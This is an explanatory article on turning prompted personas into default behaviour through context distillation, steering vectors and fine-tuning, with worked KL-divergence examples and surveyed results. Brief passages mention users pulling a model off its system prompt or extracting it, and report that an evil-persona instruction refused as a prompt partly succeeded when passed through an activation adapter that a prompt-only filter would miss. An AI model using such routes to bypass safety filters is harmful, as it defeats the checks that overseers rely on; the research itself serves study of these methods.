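# Making a Prompted Behavior Permanent: Context Distillation, Steering Vectors and Fine-Tuning

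## What does it mean to make a prompted behavior permanent?

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies that build products on one usually give it a character with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and normally hidden from the user. The prompt can make the model sarcastic or cautious, or make it answer according to a set of principles. A tendency like this that shows across many situations is called a *disposition*. A disposition created by a prompt lasts only as long as the software keeps sending the prompt.

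Making a prompted behavior permanent means changing the model, or how it runs, so that the behavior becomes its *default behavior*, which is what it does when no prompt asks for anything special. Researchers mainly use context distillation, steering vectors or supervised fine-tuning to do this. Most direct comparisons between these methods use open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The leading commercial systems are probably far larger, so these results may not carry over to them.

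### From prompt to prediction

A model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts over. In the notation of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, the next token xₜ has the probability

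p_θ(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = softmax(f_θ(x₍<t₎)),

where x₍<t₎ stands for all earlier tokens and θ for the model's *weights*. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use leaves them alone. *Activations* are the numbers that the model computes from the weights and the text at hand, layer by layer, afresh for every token.

In this formula, a system prompt s is more input text, like the user's message u. The model computes f_θ(s, u, x₍<t₎) with the prompt and f_θ(u, x₍<t₎) without it. The weights θ are the same in both cases, so the prompt affects the output only by changing the activations.

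Suppose an assistant's system prompt says, "Be sarcastic. Get the facts right, but mock the question." A user asks whether metal can go in the microwave. For simplicity, suppose the reply can start with only two tokens, "Oh" and "No". Their probabilities are 70% and 30% with the prompt, and 10% and 90% without it. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q is the *KL divergence*, the sum over all tokens of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the distributions are identical. Its value depends on their order, and here it is 1.03 from the prompted distribution to the unprompted one and 0.79 in the other direction.

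The *prompted model* is the original model with the prompt in place, and all three methods try to reproduce its behavior without the prompt. In context distillation, the prompted model is the *teacher*. The *student*, typically the same model without the prompt, trains to match the teacher's token probabilities. If the teacher gives "Oh" a 70% probability as the next token, the student learns to do the same. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only finished examples. The model trains to predict each token in sarcastic replies written by the prompted model or by people.

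Both kinds of training change weights, often through a *LoRA adapter*. The adapter keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Training adjusts only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An engineer can remove the adapter later.

A *steering vector* changes a model's activations without changing its weights. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) describes replacing an activation h in the middle of the model with h + α·w, where w is a fixed direction and α sets the strength. For the sarcastic assistant, w could come from the difference between activations with and without the prompt. Unless someone writes the vector into the weights, the software has to add it on every run, and the sarcasm stops if the software stops adding it, just as it would if the prompt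 were removed.

### Reasons to remove a prompt

The most obvious reason to make a prompted behavior permanent is to save memory and computation, but this is a weak reason in long conversations. A model stores intermediate results for every token in the context, so a prompt takes up memory in every conversation and adds some computation to every new token. Stanford NLP estimates that a prompt of 50 to 400 tokens adds under 5% to this memory once the context exceeds a few thousand tokens, and well under 1% to the computation. The memory estimate is a little low. A prompt's share is its length divided by the length of the context, so 400 tokens take up about 10% of a 4,096-token context and fall below 5% only when the context exceeds about 8,000 tokens. Even so, hardly anyone would retrain a model to save that much.

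Real prompts can be far longer, though. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) examined an always-on personal agent with a system prompt of 44,654 characters, or about 11,000 tokens at the common estimate of four characters per token. The prompt would make up more than two thirds of the context in a 5,000-token exchange. So the cost argument holds for long prompts in front of short conversations.

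Users can also get a model to stop following its prompt. *IHDec* (2026) tested a model with a built-in signal marking the system prompt as having priority. Adherence to the system prompt still fell when user messages contradicted it, and fell most when they did so twice over several turns. *IHDec* attributes much of this to the model's tendency to continue the pattern once the conversation contains replies in the user's preferred format. Whether sarcasm trained into the weights would hold up better is an empirical question. Resistance is also not always desirable, since a user whose microwave is on fire should be able to get a straight answer.

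A user may also get the model to repeat its system prompt, which matters to a company that considers its instructions confidential. Training the behavior into the model removes the prompt from the context, although the trained model may still reproduce parts of it.

Making a behavior permanent also has disadvantages. Anyone can read a prompt and rewrite it in a minute, whereas Dong and colleagues point out that each new persona in the weights needs its own data and training run. A prompt is also open to inspection. *DIAL* (2026) presents a trained adapter that steers a model's activations according to a written instruction, and reports a test on Phi-4-14B, an open model from Microsoft. The model refused to play an evil persona when prompted to, and scored 0.0 out of 100 for it. When the same instruction went to the adapter instead, where a filter that checks only prompts would miss it, the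 score rose to 24.4.

### How prompted personas fade

The most interesting reason to remove the prompt is that its effect weakens as a conversation goes on. The best current evidence comes from Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without intervention, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full persona prompt three times during the conversation slowed the decline, leaving the average at 13.2. Short corrections that named the missing symptoms worked better, leaving it at 18.9.

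The decline is steep in recent models, but it concerns one kind of persona in one scenario. The judges also saw only the latest four turns, so the score may have dropped partly because a student who had already told the story of the lost homework had fewer symptoms left to report.

Prompted behavior also fades in other set-ups. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds, all well within the length the models can handle. Over time, the models behaved more like they did with no persona. The characters faded faster when the user brought practical tasks than when the conversation was about the character. They faded less in larger models, though the effect remained significant in the largest. *DIAL* reports a starker drop in a smaller test with Gemma-2-9B. When the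 instruction to bring in some concept appeared only in the first user message, the concept score (from 0 to 2) dropped from 1.44 to 0.64 by the second turn and to 0.20 by the tenth, compared with 0.16 for a model without the instruction. Restating the instruction in every turn kept the score at 1.27.

Why this happens is only partly clear. A model weighs earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that the share of attention on the system prompt fell from turn to turn in LLaMA2-7B. The paper treats this decline as accompanying the drift, but does not prove that it causes it. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) fed small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the activations stayed. Beyond the first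 layers, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α lies between 0.55 and 0.7, so each doubling of the text removes about a third of the remaining difference. Xiang's explanation is that the prompt becomes diluted as the context grows, and artificially raising the attention on it removed or even reversed the decay.

Xiang's measurement deliberately excludes the model's own earlier replies, which matter in practice. If the history contains ten sarcastic answers, the model has ten examples of sarcasm to continue. That would fit the slower fading that Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw in talk about the character, and also part of Fraile Navarro's experiment. The agent in that experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and had the persona of "Paul", but a software fault sent the persona only with the first turn of a session. When Fraile Navarro reproduced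 the fault and followed it with automated status checks, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, for instance by treating Paul as somebody else. But after a lively exchange with a human, the agent kept the persona without its prompt in 20 of 20 sessions, at least for the next reply.

The same experiment is also the best evidence against overstating how much prompted personas fade. The model had no failures in 46 probes when the prompt was present on every turn, and restoring a missing prompt brought the Paul persona back. The sessions were short, and answering to a name is easier than showing a full set of traits. Still, a strong model may maintain a simple persona well while its prompt is in place.

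There is some evidence that a behavior drifts less when it is moved into the weights. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used a form of context distillation to train personas into a model. These personas stayed nearly constant over a dialogue in which the prompted versions declined. *Point of Order* (2025) measured how recognizable each speaker remained in simulated civic meetings. The average drift was 0.080 for fine-tuned models and 0.128 for prompted ones, though the fine-tuned models drifted less in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

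Trained-in behavior fades too. Commercial assistants are trained to be polite and impersonal, but *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this manner slipped in 17 of 23 models after a long coding session, by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3 compared with filler text of the same length. A model that would normally disclaim any preferences began to name its favorite programming language. The shift often came early. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) observed a similar drift in models with no system prompt, especially in conversations about therapy and philosophy. Trained-in behavior does not depend on text far back in the context, but the conversation can still pull the model away from it.

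### What counts as a good copy

A changed model can succeed in one respect and fail badly in another, so comparing methods requires several standards. The central one is *fidelity*, or how closely the changed model without the prompt matches the original model with it. KL divergence measures this token by token, and researchers can also compare the two models' behavior. For example, Bhargava and colleagues trained several instructions into a model, which then came within 8% of the prompted model's performance on questions not included in the training.

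*Generalization* is how far the behavior extends beyond the training material, such as whether an assistant trained to be sarcastic in conversations about kitchen appliances is also sarcastic in a code review. Bhargava and colleagues tested something similar by training a news headline about a typhoon in Japan into a model. When they asked whether someone living there could go out without an umbrella, the model mentioned the typhoon.

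*Side effects* are unintended changes to the model's other behavior, such as weaker arithmetic or a new tendency to answer harmful requests. In the same work, training the worked examples for one benchmark into the model lowered accuracy on the other benchmarks by at most 3.4%. A *prompt artifact* is an unintended trace of the prompt that the changed model keeps. For example, an assistant might announce "as instructed, I will be sarcastic" to a user who gave no such instruction. Bhargava and colleagues noticed a likely case in early tests, where models tended to bring up news they had recently been trained on when nobody had asked about it.

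Papers often report task accuracy, but a higher score can mean that the trained model is a worse copy of the prompted one. When Bhargava and colleagues gave a trained model its original prompt a second time, it beat the published score of the prompted original by 1.4 points on a set of grade-school math problems. The model had become better at these problems, which if anything made it a less faithful copy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that as personas faded, they scored closer to the ordinary assistant on safety and, in some dialogues, on general instructions, so someone tracking only those scores would have recorded the loss of the behavior as progress.

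Copying a prompted model faithfully also differs from following the prompt. Dong and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-14B to simulate a student who is bad at mathematics, and it solved 91% of the problems, compared with 92.5% when told to simulate one who is good at it. A perfect copy of the model prompted to be bad would also solve 91%. They cut that figure to 11% by amplifying the prompt's effect during generation, which made the model follow the instruction much better but behave much less like the prompted model. Likewise, if the prompted sarcastic assistant turns earnest whenever someone asks about taxes, a faithful copy will too.

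## How does context distillation move a prompt into the weights?

Context distillation trains the model without the prompt to match the prompted model directly, by reducing the KL divergence between the two. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method at Anthropic, when the company's models only continued text and needed a prompt to act like an assistant. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Removing it would free up a lot of context, since its 4,600 words left only about 1,500 tokens in a window of 8,192.

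### Copying probabilities

Their loss function is

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)).

Here C is the prompt, X is some text, p₀ is the original model with its weights fixed, and p_θ is the student, which never sees C. This is the *forward* KL divergence, meaning the teacher's distribution comes first.

In practice, an engineer begins by collecting queries, such as questions that users might ask. The teacher receives the prompt and a query, and usually writes a reply. For each token of the reply, the software records the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the possible tokens at that point. The student then receives the same query and reply without the prompt, and training adjusts its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the recorded ones. With s for the prompt, u for the query and x for the reply, the loss for one reply is the sum over its tokens of

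KL(p₀(xₜ | s, u, x₍<t₎) ‖ p_θ(xₜ | u, x₍<t₎)).

In the 2021 version, the teacher only scored existing text instead of generating its own. Half of that text was general pretraining text and half came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The teacher was always the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, so the smaller students were trained to imitate a bigger model rather than prompted copies of themselves. To save storage, Askell and colleagues kept only the teacher's 50 most likely tokens at each position and combined the rest of the vocabulary, some 65,000 tokens, into one extra category.

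Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt teaches it that such text is common, rather than making it respond as if it had just read the prompt. Askell and colleagues showed this with the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 63. A model with this sequence in its context assigns a high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the sequence assigns a very high probability to the next number once a count is under way, but not to 64 at the start of a new text. Likewise, fine-tuning on the words "Be sarcastic" mostly makes a model more likely to write those words.

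### One token by hand

Suppose the sarcastic assistant is answering the question about metal in the microwave, and the reply so far reads "Putting a fork in there is a". The teacher gives "brilliant" a probability of 0.70 and "terrible" 0.30. The student, without the prompt, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The forward KL divergence is

0.70 · ln(0.70/0.05) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.95) ≈ 1.85 − 0.35 = 1.50 nats,

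where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Training lowers this number by changing the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. That gives 0.05 − 0.70 = −0.65 for "brilliant" and 0.95 − 0.30 = +0.65 for "terrible". Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises the score of "brilliant" and lowers the score of "terrible". If one step moved each score by 0.65, the student's probability of "brilliant" would rise from 0.05 to 0.16, and the loss would fall to about 0.72. (Real training changes the weights, and through them many scores at once.)

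The push weakens as the gap closes, and stops at 0.70. If the student overshot to 0.90, the slope for "brilliant" would be +0.20 and training would lower the probability again. So the student also learns to answer "terrible" three times in ten, as the prompted teacher does, rather than exaggerating the teacher's preference for "brilliant".

The order of the two distributions matters because the loss grows without limit as the student's probability for a word the teacher might write approaches zero. If the student gave "brilliant" a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 2.62. Forward KL therefore pushes the student hardest to give probability to whatever the teacher might write.

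### The first results

Askell and colleagues found that the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many, but not all, of their tests. The distilled models also picked up the prompt's drawbacks, as a faithful copy should. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt and distillation both lowered accuracy slightly, with no clear dependence on model size.

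The prompt and distillation also reduced toxic text, by similar amounts in the larger models. The prompted and distilled models received each passage inside a request for a non-toxic completion, whereas the plain model received only the passage, so some of the drop relative to the plain model may come from the request itself.

Contractors who compared replies side by side slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled one, choosing it about 53% of the time. A much shorter prompt, with a single example conversation, did about as well as distillation. Against the full prompt, the short prompt won 44% and 47% of comparisons at the two model sizes tested, and the distilled models won 46% at both.

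Distillation also beat fine-tuning on the prompt's text, but much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the models two example conversations as a prompt. Distillation may have mainly taught the models that they were in a conversation with a helpful assistant, which two examples can convey just as well.

These experiments are still notable for including a 52-billion-parameter model. But they distilled ordinary assistant behavior, which current models show by default, so they are weak evidence about distilling a persona that conflicts with a model's earlier training.

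### From one assistant to any prompt

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) generalized the method in *Learning by Distilling Context*. The student can keep a short prompt of its own, and the teacher can reason at length before giving an answer that the student learns to give directly. In one experiment, they distilled task instructions into a model with 11 billion parameters. On ten tasks, the average score for overlap with reference answers was 43.4 with the instructions, 9.0 without them and 34.7 after distillation, so the student recovered about three quarters of the gain from the instructions.

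*Prompt Baking* applied the method to personas. Bhargava and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They took their queries from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, and could use the same questions for any prompt. The prompted model wrote the replies. Training often took as little as five minutes.

The trained models reproduced the effect of worked examples even more closely than the effect of instructions. On six benchmarks of mathematics, programming, science and common sense, a model with the examples in its weights scored within 1.4% of a model with the examples in its context. News did not transfer as well. On 20 questions about the arrest and release of Telegram's founder, a model answered 65% correctly with the arrest headline in its prompt and 55% with the headline in its weights. For the release headline, the figures were 70% and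 57.5%, and for both headlines together, they were 80% and 77.5%.

The paper's most detailed example is a prompt that tells the model to always be sad. Bhargava and colleagues compared the likelihoods that the prompted model and the trained model assigned to the same replies, and measured agreement with r², which is 1 when agreement is perfect. They report a rise from −16.24 to 0.96 in the text, but from 0.69 to 0.98 in the figure caption. A squared correlation cannot be negative, so the two pairs may come from different definitions of r². Both final values are above 0.95, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

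The measured sadness rose smoothly during training, so stopping early gave a partial effect. A half-trained model wrote moderately sad text instead of alternating between cheerful and miserable replies. Partial training worked less well for facts and sometimes led the model to invent related information. *To be or not to be?* (2023) had already described another way to get partial strength, by distilling the prompt fully into a LoRA adapter and then multiplying the adapter by a chosen factor. This is more convenient because an engineer can turn the sarcasm up or down after training.

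Bhargava and colleagues also describe the trained personas that resisted fading as amplified, meaning stronger than the prompted ones. Even their steadiness is a failure of fidelity, since a perfect copy of the prompted model would fade too. This is probably because training used the teacher's replies to single questions, given when the prompt was still fresh, so the student learned the persona at full strength and saw no examples of it weakening. Distilling a persona from long conversations might copy the fading too.

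Later work has supported the choice of loss. Bhargava and colleagues found that, for a given amount of data, the student generalized only if it was trained on enough of the teacher's distribution, not just the top few tokens. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Doc-to-LoRA*, while training a network to produce adapters from documents. Halfway through training, the version that matched the teacher's probabilities scored 0.819 on questions about the documents, relative to a model given the documents, while a version trained only to predict the next token scored 0.763. The text has changed most, because in many newer versions of the method the student writes the replies and the teacher scores them.

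### Why the choice of queries matters

The loss measures the gap between teacher and student only on the queries in the training set. On other queries, the student's behavior depends on how it generalizes. For example, if the prompt asks for sarcasm and every training query is about kitchen appliances, a student that is sarcastic about everything can have the same loss as one that is sarcastic only about kitchen appliances.

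Snell and colleagues ran into this problem. They trained a student to perform each of four tasks when given the task's index number instead of its instructions. They then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. When each number appeared only with inputs from its own task, the student learned to identify the task from the kind of text and largely ignored the number. It scored 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one, where a student that followed the number would have scored low. Mixing the inputs across tasks cut the score with the wrong number to 16% and left the score with the right number almost unchanged, at 70%.

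The number of queries also matters, at least for facts. Charakorn and colleagues distilled single SQuAD passages into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using questions generated by another model. With 20 questions per passage, the student reached 51% of the score of a model that could read the passage. With 100 questions, it reached 65%. When they trained the student on the exact question used in the test, it reached 99%. The adapter evidently had enough capacity but lacked training on the right questions.

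A disposition such as sarcasm is probably easier to distill than the contents of a passage, because it shows in the answers to almost any question, while a fact like the date of a battle comes up in only a few. That would explain why general SQuAD questions were good enough for the instructions in *Prompt Baking*. But the training questions should still include cases where the prompt calls for restraint, such as a user reporting a fire, if the prompted assistant drops the jokes there.

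### One training run per prompt

The queries can be reused for a new prompt, but little else can. Changing "be sarcastic" to "be sarcastic but never about food" changes the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher has to answer the queries again and the student has to match the new answers. The resulting adapter encodes only one prompt, and the training doesn't teach the model how to turn prompts in general into weights.

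A distillation run of a few minutes on a small model is practical for a company with one persona, but the time becomes a problem when every user has a different prompt or the text changes constantly. Charakorn and colleagues needed more than ten minutes for each passage in the test with 100 questions per passage.

They proposed to pay most of this cost in advance with a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Doc-to-LoRA takes a text s and produces an adapter H(s) for a frozen language model with weights θ. During training, it sees millions of texts, each with several questions, and learns to minimize the average of

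KL(p_θ(x | s, u) ‖ p_{θ+H(s)}(x | u)).

This is still the context distillation loss, but training adjusts the hypernetwork, which has to work for all the texts, instead of a separate adapter for each. After training, the frozen model reads a new text once and the hypernetwork converts the resulting activations into an adapter, all in less than a second. A long text is split into chunks and their adapters are joined together, so a longer text gets a larger adapter.

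On SQuAD, the generated adapters gave Gemma 2 2B 82.5% of the score it reached with the passage in its context. They did better than ordinary distillation with a limited number of questions, though Charakorn and colleagues expect distillation with hundreds or thousands of questions to do better still. Training the hypernetwork took five days on eight high-end processors, and each language model needs its own hypernetwork.

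In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented CLIK, a generator that produces all the adapter's weights jointly, so that the changes to one layer can depend on the changes to others. They tested it with Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on six question-answering benchmarks, with the model instructed to output only the answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, CLIK averaged 30.0 and a retrained Doc-to-LoRA 13.6, while the model with the document in its context averaged 50.4.

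Much of the difference between the two generators is in how well the model follows the instruction. On SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA's answers contained nearly as much of the correct wording as CLIK's (79% against 82%), but also far more unnecessary text. An adapter can therefore carry a document's content and still make the model worse at following other instructions. CLIK also had trouble when the document contradicted what the model had already learned, following the document in 56% of such cases, compared with 85% for the model that had the document in its context.

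Until recently, no one had shown such generators working for language models above about 14 billion parameters. Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, built one for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion. With adapters made from unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted the next token of the correct text 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% without an adapter. Model size is therefore no longer a basic obstacle, though next-token accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model would answer questions. Devine and colleagues also trained on correct text instead of the prompted model's probabilities, to avoid copying a weak teacher. This makes sense for documents, but it doesn't suit a persona, where the goal is to copy the teacher's behavior.

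### Documents or dispositions?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns documents, and it may not carry over to dispositions. Charakorn and colleagues tested one very short system prompt, "You are a useful assistant.", but only to look for side effects. They put it in place of the passage and asked the usual SQuAD questions. With the sentence in its context, the model scored 0.201 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary distillation of the sentence left the score at 0.211, but the adapter from Doc-to-LoRA cut it to 0.096. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about the text it has absorbed. This would be a problem for a sarcastic assistant, which has to answer questions about subjects other than its prompt.

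In another test, the hypernetwork generated the adapter from the question, and the passage stayed in the context. The model often included the right answer, but surrounded it with so much other text that its precision was only 0.044. The hypernetwork had never trained on questions as input, so the result shows that it can encode a request in an adapter to some extent, but not yet well enough to be usable.

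Other generators have moved closer to behavior. *vSFT* (2026) lists task descriptions, documents, code repositories and agent skills as earlier uses, and adds verbal feedback from a supervisor. Agent skills are perhaps the closest to a system prompt, since they come from instruction files that agent software normally places in the context. According to Devine and colleagues, LatentSkill turned these files into adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model and did better than placing the same files in the context. That is encouraging for procedures, but task success does not measure fidelity.

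Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, tested a behavior similar to caution. Their network turns a selection of safety policies, on subjects such as privacy or misinformation, into an adapter for a reasoning model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. With an adapter for all the policies, the larger model responded safely to 97.6% of harmful requests, compared with 93.6% when the policies were in its prompt and 80.0% with neither. The network also worked for some combinations of policies that were not in its training data. Each individual policy was in that data, however, so the test does not show how well the network would handle a new one. The researchers trained it on sampled responses and preferences between them, without trying to match the prompted model's probabilities, and the higher safety score shows that the adapted model behaves differently from the prompted one.

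The best evidence of generalization to new cases concerns writing style. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) used context distillation to train a network that adapts a model to individual users. Its adapters achieved the best or nearly the best overlap with reference texts in almost every setting, though overlap in wording is only a rough measure of style. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) measured style more directly, with a classifier that identifies authors. For authors new to the system, the generated adapters raised the style score by 8.5 points over a model with no examples, while the rate at which judges preferred the text fell by only 1.9 points. A conventional adapter given the author's examples imitated the style better, but its preference rate fell to 39.0%. The generator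 worked from samples of an author's writing, so whether a one-line instruction to be sarcastic would be enough is untested.

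## Should the student learn from the teacher's text or from its own?

When the teacher writes the training replies, the student trains only on continuing the teacher's text. In use, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*.

Suppose a student trained on the sarcastic teacher's replies still begins one reply in twenty with an earnest "Great question!" None of the teacher's replies began that way, so the student never learned how the prompted model would continue from there, perhaps by turning the opening into a joke. The student will probably continue earnestly, and each earnest sentence makes another more likely. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of role-playing models, cites a result from imitation learning that the accumulated error can grow with the square of the dialogue's length.

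In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. (In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, here the student.) Training on the teacher's text is *off-policy*. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used on-policy distillation to combine several specialized teachers in one model. Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 comes closer to context distillation, because its teacher was the same model with a hint in its context that described the desired behavior. So the method works at commercial scale, but these uses are not evidence of how faithfully it copies a persona.

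### Letting the student write

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, applied the idea to system prompts. In each training step, the student receives a question without the system prompt and writes a complete reply. The software then gives the teacher the system prompt, the question and the student's reply. The teacher writes nothing, but at each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

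KL(p_θ(xₜ | u, x₍<t₎) ‖ p₀(xₜ | s, u, x₍<t₎)),

averaged over the tokens of the reply. Here s is the prompt, u the question and x the reply, as before. The next step uses new replies from the updated student. Ye and colleagues ran 50 such steps with 128 examples each, and saved computation by comparing only the 256 tokens that the student considered most likely.

If the student learns from its own text and writes "Great question!", the teacher scores what comes next, which trains the student to recover from its mistake. The teacher also gives that opening a low probability, so training makes the mistake rarer.

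### Which distribution comes first

This loss is the *reverse* KL divergence, with the student's distribution first.

Suppose a prompt makes the assistant begin its replies in one of two sarcastic styles. It uses dry understatement 49.5% of the time, mock enthusiasm 49.5% of the time, and an earnest opening in the remaining 1%. In the order dry, earnest, mock, the teacher's distribution is (0.495, 0.01, 0.495). Student A is nearly always dry, with (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Student B uses each opening a third of the time. For student A, the forward KL divergence is

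0.495 · ln(0.495/0.98) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.01) + 0.495 · ln(0.495/0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 0 + 1.93 = 1.59,

and the reverse KL divergence is

0.98 · ln(0.98/0.495) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.495) ≈ 0.67 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.63.

| | Student A (nearly always dry) | Student B (a third each) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.59 | 0.36 |
| Reverse KL | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Forward KL favors student B because it weights each term by the teacher's probability, so student A's near-total loss of mock enthusiasm counts heavily. Reverse KL weights each term by the student's probability instead, so that loss counts for little, while student B's many earnest openings count heavily. It therefore favors student A.

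For a prompt that produces several styles, reverse KL tends to produce a student that stays in character but may keep only one of the styles. Forward KL tends to keep all the styles but also produces replies that the teacher would rarely give. A reader would probably prefer the reverse KL student after one reply but notice its monotony after a hundred. Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice matters only to the extent that the student cannot match the teacher or training stops early.

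There is some evidence that on-policy self-distillation makes a model's answers less varied in practice. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs, using a teacher that had a correct solution in its context. The student did well on its first attempt, but further attempts rarely solved anything new, and it tried fewer kinds of route than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. In a toy problem with two equally good groups of answers, the same method kept only the group the model had slightly favored at the start.

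This result carries over only partly to system prompts. In these experiments, the teacher's context was a solution sampled from the student's own successes, so common solutions appeared there more often and training made them even more common. A fixed system prompt doesn't create that feedback loop, and a student that fully minimized reverse KL would match the prompted model, including its full range of styles.

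### Results with system prompts

Ye and colleagues tested two prompts that another system had optimized for specific tasks. One tells the model to answer medical questions carefully and explain its reasoning, and the other tells it how to judge whether a statement is offensive or hateful. The teacher was always the original model with frozen weights, and the student started as a copy of it. The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 test questions per task.

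| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Distilled off-policy | Distilled on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

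On-policy training scored higher in five of the six cases. The exception is Llama-3.2-3B on the safety task, where the methods practically tied.

On-policy training also reduced performance less on a task the student wasn't trained for. Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B and tested the student on medical questions. The on-policy student scored about 4 points higher than the off-policy one and roughly kept its original accuracy. A likely reason is that the on-policy student trains on text it already tends to write, so matching the teacher on that text takes smaller changes to its weights.

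These results are good evidence that on-policy training makes a better medical or safety classifier, but only weak evidence that the student copies the prompted model more closely. Every distilled student in the table beat the prompted model it was supposed to imitate. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, the off-policy student scored 4.6 points above the prompted model and the on-policy student 9.9 points above, so the off-policy student was the closer copy by this measure. Even equal accuracy would not show that a student is a faithful copy, because two models can reach the same score by getting different questions right.

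Ye and colleagues suggest that students can beat the prompted model because they also learn from the training questions, which the original model never saw. The teacher had no answer key, so the students probably learned less about medicine than about how to handle this type of question. The unprompted Llama-3.2-3B's safety score of 30.7% supports this explanation. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%, so many of the model's replies probably lacked an answer in the required format. Much of the jump to 83% may come from learning that format.

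The choice of checkpoints also favors high scores. Ye and colleagues saved the model every two training steps and reported the average of the three checkpoints that scored best on the test questions. They don't appear to have made a similar selection for the prompted model, since it has no checkpoints to choose from.

*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built on the same code and data but averaged the last three checkpoints, whatever their scores. The unprompted students then scored below the prompted original in seven of eight settings. On medical questions, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.8% without the prompt, 79.2% with it and 77.1% after distillation. Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing from the prompt, and after distillation it scored below its original unprompted score on both tasks.

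Checkpoint selection may not explain the whole difference, since Wang and colleagues optimized a separate prompt for each model and trained for twice as many steps. They also ran each experiment only once. Still, it would be unwise to expect a distilled student to beat its prompted teacher. Wang and colleagues also found more forgetting. When they distilled the medical prompt on-policy into Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on the safety task dropped substantially as training went on. (They mainly studied the harm from giving a trained student its prompt back, which is a separate problem.)

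### Is it the text or the loss?

In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, the off-policy students trained on the teacher's text with forward KL, and the on-policy students trained on their own text with reverse KL. Either the choice of text or the direction of the KL could be responsible for the better scores.

*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used forward KL throughout and changed only whether the teacher (off-policy) or the student (on-policy) wrote the training text. On questions about recent natural disasters, off-policy training reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth as many training tokens, but on-policy training reached a higher final accuracy. On chemistry questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 65.3% with off-policy training and to 71.0% with on-policy training. So training on the student's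 own text helps even without reverse KL, but it is slower.

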